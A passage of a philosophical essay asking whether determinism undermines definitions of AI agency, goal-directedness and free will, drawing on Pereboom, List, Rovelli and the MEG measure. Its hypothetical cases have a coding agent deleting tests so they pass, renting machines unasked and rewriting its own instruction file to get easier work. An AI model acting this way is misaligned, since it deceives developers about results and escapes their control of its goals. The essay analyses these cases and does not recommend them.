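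Mele also describes Sally, a kind woman whose values a team of psychologists replaces overnight with those of a killer named Chuck. They leave her memories alone, so she wakes up surprised by her new desire to kill a neighbour, but she finds that it fits her values perfectly and acts on it. Chuck himself set out years ago to become wholehearted about cruelty. Many people hold him responsible but not Sally, although the two now have much the same motives. A vendor does something similar to what the psychologists did when it replaces the model behind an agent and leaves the agent's notes in place.

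The replies fall into two groups, depending on which premise they reject. Some philosophers accept that the manipulated agent is responsible. John Martin Fischer accepts this about Ernie in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, arguing that the intentions of whoever created Ernie are irrelevant to what he is responsible for as an adult. Michael McKenna reasons in the opposite direction from Pereboom, starting with Case 4. He says an open-minded person should begin undecided about whether Plum is responsible in that case and, if the cases really don't differ, should end up undecided about Case 1 as well.

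Others look for a difference between the manipulated agent and the ordinary one, such as that the manipulators bypassed the victim's own capacities for judgement. De Marco and Cyr report the usual worry that somebody can invent a new case that meets the proposed condition. For example, Diana can't have bypassed Ernie's capacities, because he didn't have any yet.

In Case 1, as Pereboom describes it in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, the neuroscientists add exactly 15 units of selfishness, the least that will make Plum decide to kill. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, it would have taken 16 units, and he would not have decided to kill. Plum therefore still responds to reasons, and Pereboom designs the case this way to keep Plum's agency intact. An experimenter who varied Plum's circumstances would find that his policy changed too, so Plum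 would pass the adaptation test.

That test even detects a difference that worried another philosopher, Eddy Nahmias. If Plum had been more altruistic, the neuroscientists would presumably have raised the dose, since manipulators tend to adjust until they get what they want. Nothing in Case 4 would adjust like this. Pereboom answers by stipulating that the equipment stops at 15 units. Without that stipulation, the neuroscientists do part of the adapting, as a thermostat's makers do.

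Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that the manipulation changes the kind of causal process that leads to the killing, so the killing no longer counts as an exercise of Plum's intentional agency. If he is right, a model whose activations researchers overwrite halfway through a task may not be acting either. But the reason would be the direct intervention, not determinism.

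### Choice without an open future

Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true. In a recent survey of professional philosophers, almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists, according to List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*

Harry Frankfurt's version concerns desires about desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. On Frankfurt's account, people act freely when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. An addict who gives in to an unwanted craving therefore does not act freely, while someone who helps a friend and endorses their own wish to help does. Because Frankfurt thinks the origin of the desires makes no difference, he accepts that most manipulated agents are free and responsible. Case D is the closest match in the developer's night. If the agent rewrote its purpose because it wanted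 a different purpose to govern its later sessions, the edit would express something like a desire about its own desires. Pereboom's Plum also meets Frankfurt's condition, which Pereboom takes as evidence that the condition isn't enough.

Dennett argues that people have exaggerated what free choice requires. In his view, it doesn't require the power to break the laws of nature, or control over everything that shaped one's character. Judges don't look for such powers when they distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. In some of his writings, Dennett adds that free choice doesn't even require alternatives. Martin Luther supposedly told the church that he could do no other, and we still credit him with the decision. List disagrees about Luther and thinks he could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values.

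List therefore has to explain how a deterministic system can have alternatives. He requires three things for free will: the system acts on something like beliefs and desires, it has more than one course of action open to it, and those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. The second is difficult, and his solution depends on the level at which the system is described. Suppose, as a toy example, that the agent in case A could be in any of four detailed states when it notices that time is short.

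| Detailed state | What the program does next |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rents machines |
| 2 | Rents machines |
| 3 | Leaves the developer a message |
| 4 | Runs only the most important tests |

Each detailed state has exactly one successor, so the program is deterministic. But an explanation in terms of goals describes only an agent that wants the tests to pass and is short of time. That description fits all four rows and leaves three different actions possible. List claims that alternatives at this level are the ones that matter for free will, because this is the level at which we explain choices.

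A spinning coin poses a difficulty because the description "a spinning coin" also covers many detailed states and leaves both heads and tails open. List can exclude the coin because it has no beliefs or desires. He also excludes chess computers and thermostats, because we can explain what they do without saying they make choices. An incompatibilist, someone who denies that free choice and determinism can coexist, will still object that the agent really was in state 1 and never had the power to be in state 3. I think the two sides mean different things by "could" here.

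 The working definitions don't require either side to win.

*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies List's conditions to two agents built from language models. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik is an invented assassination drone. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain their behavior is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. The Debrief quotes him as concluding that to predict what such agents do, we must assume they have free will. Because Spitenik is invented, it can illustrate what a definition implies but isn't evidence of how real drones behave. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because Martela is referring to "functional" free will, which means meeting List's three conditions.

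*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts List's conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It calls what List describes functional autonomy, and reserves strong free will for systems that can revise their ultimate goals in the light of their values. It argues that this requires consciousness and emotions such as resentment, which current AI lacks. The dispute affects what we call free will, but a system without feelings could still rewrite its instruction file, and the developer would still have to deal with the result.

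### Leaving out the physical links

Physicists face a related puzzle because they often describe experiments as if someone outside the laws of physics were free to press a piston or not. Rovelli (2020), in *Agency in Physics*, argues that calling something an agent means describing events while ignoring some of the physical links between them. A gas heats up under compression whether a person pushes a piston or wind drives air down a mountainside. The person and the wind each count as an agent in that description because the physicist has decided not to trace their causes.

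Rovelli then separates several kinds of agent. A meteorite hitting the Moon is an external agent, whose history the observer leaves out. A computer that controls a door is an internal agent, whose workings we could reconstruct. A person deciding whether to open the door is an independent agent, whose workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. All of these are consistent with determinism, because the same large-scale past is compatible with many microscopic histories, which can lead to different large-scale futures.

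This removes the apparent conflict, but it makes a poor safety test. A language-model agent would count as independent today and as merely internal once researchers learned to reconstruct its workings, even though the agent itself hadn't changed. Rovelli's simplest model of choosing also requires very little, only a warm body that occasionally passes heat to one of several cooler ones. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) calls his account weak because it admits almost any interacting system, and requires an agent to model its surroundings and use the model in later interactions. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti's own threshold is still low, since they think even four electrons could meet it.

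Rovelli's idea does help with a remark by Rajcic and Søgaard. They write that the causal diagrams behind MEG, the measure that compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing, presume that an agent's behaviour is "uncaused". They are criticising the diagrams for leaving out the influence of other agents, such as a second mouse after the same cheese, although out of context the remark looks like the determinism objection.

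Even read literally, the remark misdescribes the diagrams. Kenton and colleagues do at first leave a decision variable without an equation, which omits a physical link in Rovelli's sense. But once a policy is specified, it supplies that equation, and the decision becomes a function of what the agent observes, plus a random input if the policy uses one. Their fuller graph is meant to show what causes a policy, so it doesn't treat the policy as uncaused. It includes arrows into the policy, such as the one from the slipperiness of the mouse's icy grid.

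The complaint about other agents applies more strongly to MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues define for a single decision-maker. Kenton and colleagues allow several agents, each with its own utility, whose policies can influence one another in a circle. An observer must then assume something about how the agents settle, for instance that each ends up with the best policy given everyone else's. This requirement limits the method's use, and would do so even if determinism were false.

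### Testing each definition

Determinism undercuts a definition only if the definition contains a premise that determinism would make false, and MEG contains none. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy gets the highest possible MEG score if it is the only optimal policy for the goal, and such a policy is deterministic. A policy that picks every move at random scores zero. If a mouse always heads for the cheese, replacing some of its moves with coin flips would lower its score.

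| Share of moves decided by a coin | How often it heads for the cheese | MEG score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.37 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.08 |
| All | 50% | 0 |

A mouse's MEG score for the goal of reaching cheese depends on whether its moves change with the cheese's location. Determinism doesn't guarantee a high score, since a mouse that always runs left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero. The probabilities in MEG's formula describe an observer's prediction of the mouse's moves, so using them doesn't require the mouse's behavior to be truly random.

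Determinism does not undercut the ratio of effort to ability, though this measure looks more vulnerable. The ratio compares a model's performance with the best that a model of its abilities could achieve, which seems to imply that the model could have done better. On van Inwagen's argument, it could not have, given exactly the same past. But the researchers estimated ability from the same model's performance on separate subtasks. "It can measure a block five times" describes what the model does under other prompts, in the way that a sleeping pianist can play the piano. It does not imply that the same moment could be repeated with a different result.

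The adaptation test depends on what a system would do if things were different, which is easy to work out in a deterministic model. In the causal models that Kenton and colleagues use, a fixed equation determines each variable from its causes and unobserved inputs. To intervene, one replaces an equation and calculates the consequences. If the cheese had usually been on the left, the mouse would have gone left. That can be true even if the mouse could not have gone left with the cheese on the right. List's requirement that beliefs and desires make the difference likewise depends on what the agent would have done without a certain intention.

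Self-made subgoals require only a planner that compares the predicted results of its options. An action counts as an option if the planner evaluates it, even if the system was never going to take it, as with thousands of the moves a chess program evaluates. Definitions based on training do require causation, because tracing a goal to a grader means claiming that the grader produced it. Shea's test for a system's own purposes also concerns causal history, and a hare in a deterministic world would still have the history he describes.

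Self-modification can seem paradoxical for a different reason. If a machine's rules describe everything it will ever do, how can it change them? Turing raised this puzzle and answered that learning changes only rules of "a rather less pretentious kind", which hold for a while. He compared them to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because its own procedure for amendment lets people alter the text. In symbols, let $F$ be the fixed rule by which a machine carries out whatever program it has stored, $p_t$ the stored program at step $t$, and $o_t$ what it observes. Then

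$$(a_t,\ p_{t+1}) = F(p_t,\ o_t)$$

gives its action and its next program. $F$ never changes, while $p$ may change at every step. In case D, the model's weights and the harness play the part of $F$, and the instruction file is part of $p$. The edit is an ordinary computable step.

For a change to count as goal revision rather than drift, the agent's decision must also cause its later behaviour. Determinism does not rule this out either, because a decision can have effects in a deterministic world.

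### Why randomness settles nothing

The randomness in language models' output doesn't answer the objection. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random. Suppose one token leads to repairing the program and another to deleting the tests, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. At half the normal temperature they become 84% and 16%, at double they become 60% and 40%, and at zero the software always picks the likelier token. If randomness gave the agent a choice, the developer could give it more choice by raising the temperature.

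Software typically generates its "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting value, and the same starting value yields the same numbers. If an engineer replaced this generator with a detector of radioactive decay, the numbers would come from physical chance. The agent would still delete the tests in 30% of such cases, and the danger would be the same. The weights and the prompt set that rate, and the random numbers only determine on which nights the deletion happens.

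Philosophers find the same thing with people. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, whose values psychologists replace as they did Sally's, but who lives in a world that is not fully deterministic. Until the last moment, Paru could kill one neighbour, kill the other or fall unconscious. Anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse Paru too. They caution that it is harder to construct a convincing case of this kind for someone like Ernie, whose designer intervened only before Ernie was born. Pereboom makes a related point, which *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* lists as the disappearing agent objection. If everything about an agent leaves two decisions open and which one occurs is a matter of chance, the agent has not settled which it makes.

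Turing recognised that randomness can help a machine learn. Guessing at random avoids long stretches with no solutions and works well when there are many, as he expected when a machine searches for behaviour that will satisfy its teacher. The curious robot arm picks some of its tasks at random for a similar reason. This helps it find out where it can improve, but doesn't give it any more authorship of its goals.

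### Being the ultimate source

The objection does defeat one kind of definition, under which a system chooses its own goals only if it is their ultimate source, so that nothing outside it explains why it has them. If the agent in case D rewrote its purpose because it preferred easier work, that preference came from somewhere, probably training. To be the ultimate source, the agent would have to have chosen that preference too, on the basis of an earlier preference it had also chosen. The series has to start with something the agent did not choose.

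Adding chance does not help, because a preference that arose at random is no more the agent's own work than one that was determined. This suggests that determinism is not the obstacle. Mickelson (2015) makes this point about Mele's story of Ernie. The story's premises show at most that free will and deterministic laws never occur together, which would also be true if free will were impossible under any laws. The problem may be that no one creates their own starting character. *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* also attributes the problem to something other than determinism, namely the special initial conditions that make Ernie open to manipulation.

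A definition that requires ultimate sourcehood therefore excludes every AI system and every person, so it can't be used to distinguish a safe agent from a dangerous one. None of the threat models requires ultimate sourcehood, or even a system that sets its own final goals. Yamada's strong autonomy requires only that a system be able to revise its values, wherever the first ones came from. The same is true of the strong free will in *The Pragmatist Approach*, as long as the values that guide a revision may themselves have outside causes.

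### Blame and desert

Determinism also matters for blame. Pereboom argues that causes beyond an agent's control rule out what he calls basic desert, the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame simply because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming them does any good. He accepts that a compatibilist can judge the cases differently without being irrational. If he is right, nobody could justify punishing the agent in case B by saying it deserved to suffer. Most people would probably reject that justification already, for reasons that have more to do with whether the agent can suffer or understand morality.

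List argues that free will, as he defines it, is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela argues that developers pass their own moral convictions on to AI and need to know enough moral philosophy to prepare it for hard decisions. This advice would be just as sound if no machine had free will.

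The developer could give up the idea of desert and still do most of what they want to do. Pereboom thinks that determinism threatens statements like "you ought not to have done that" if they imply that the person could have refrained. But one can still tell a husband who can't control his abusive behaviour that he ought not to behave that way in future, provided that he may become able to stop and that saying so may help. Instructing a system not to delete tests, retraining it and locking the test files likewise rely on causes having effects.

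Determinism also doesn't allow a company to shift the blame to its software, or a critic to shift all the blame to the company. If causes beyond one's control remove basic desert, they remove it from both the engineers who chose the grader and the model that learned from it. A court that makes the company pay would need other grounds, such as what its engineers knew, what they could have checked and whether liability would make other companies more careful.
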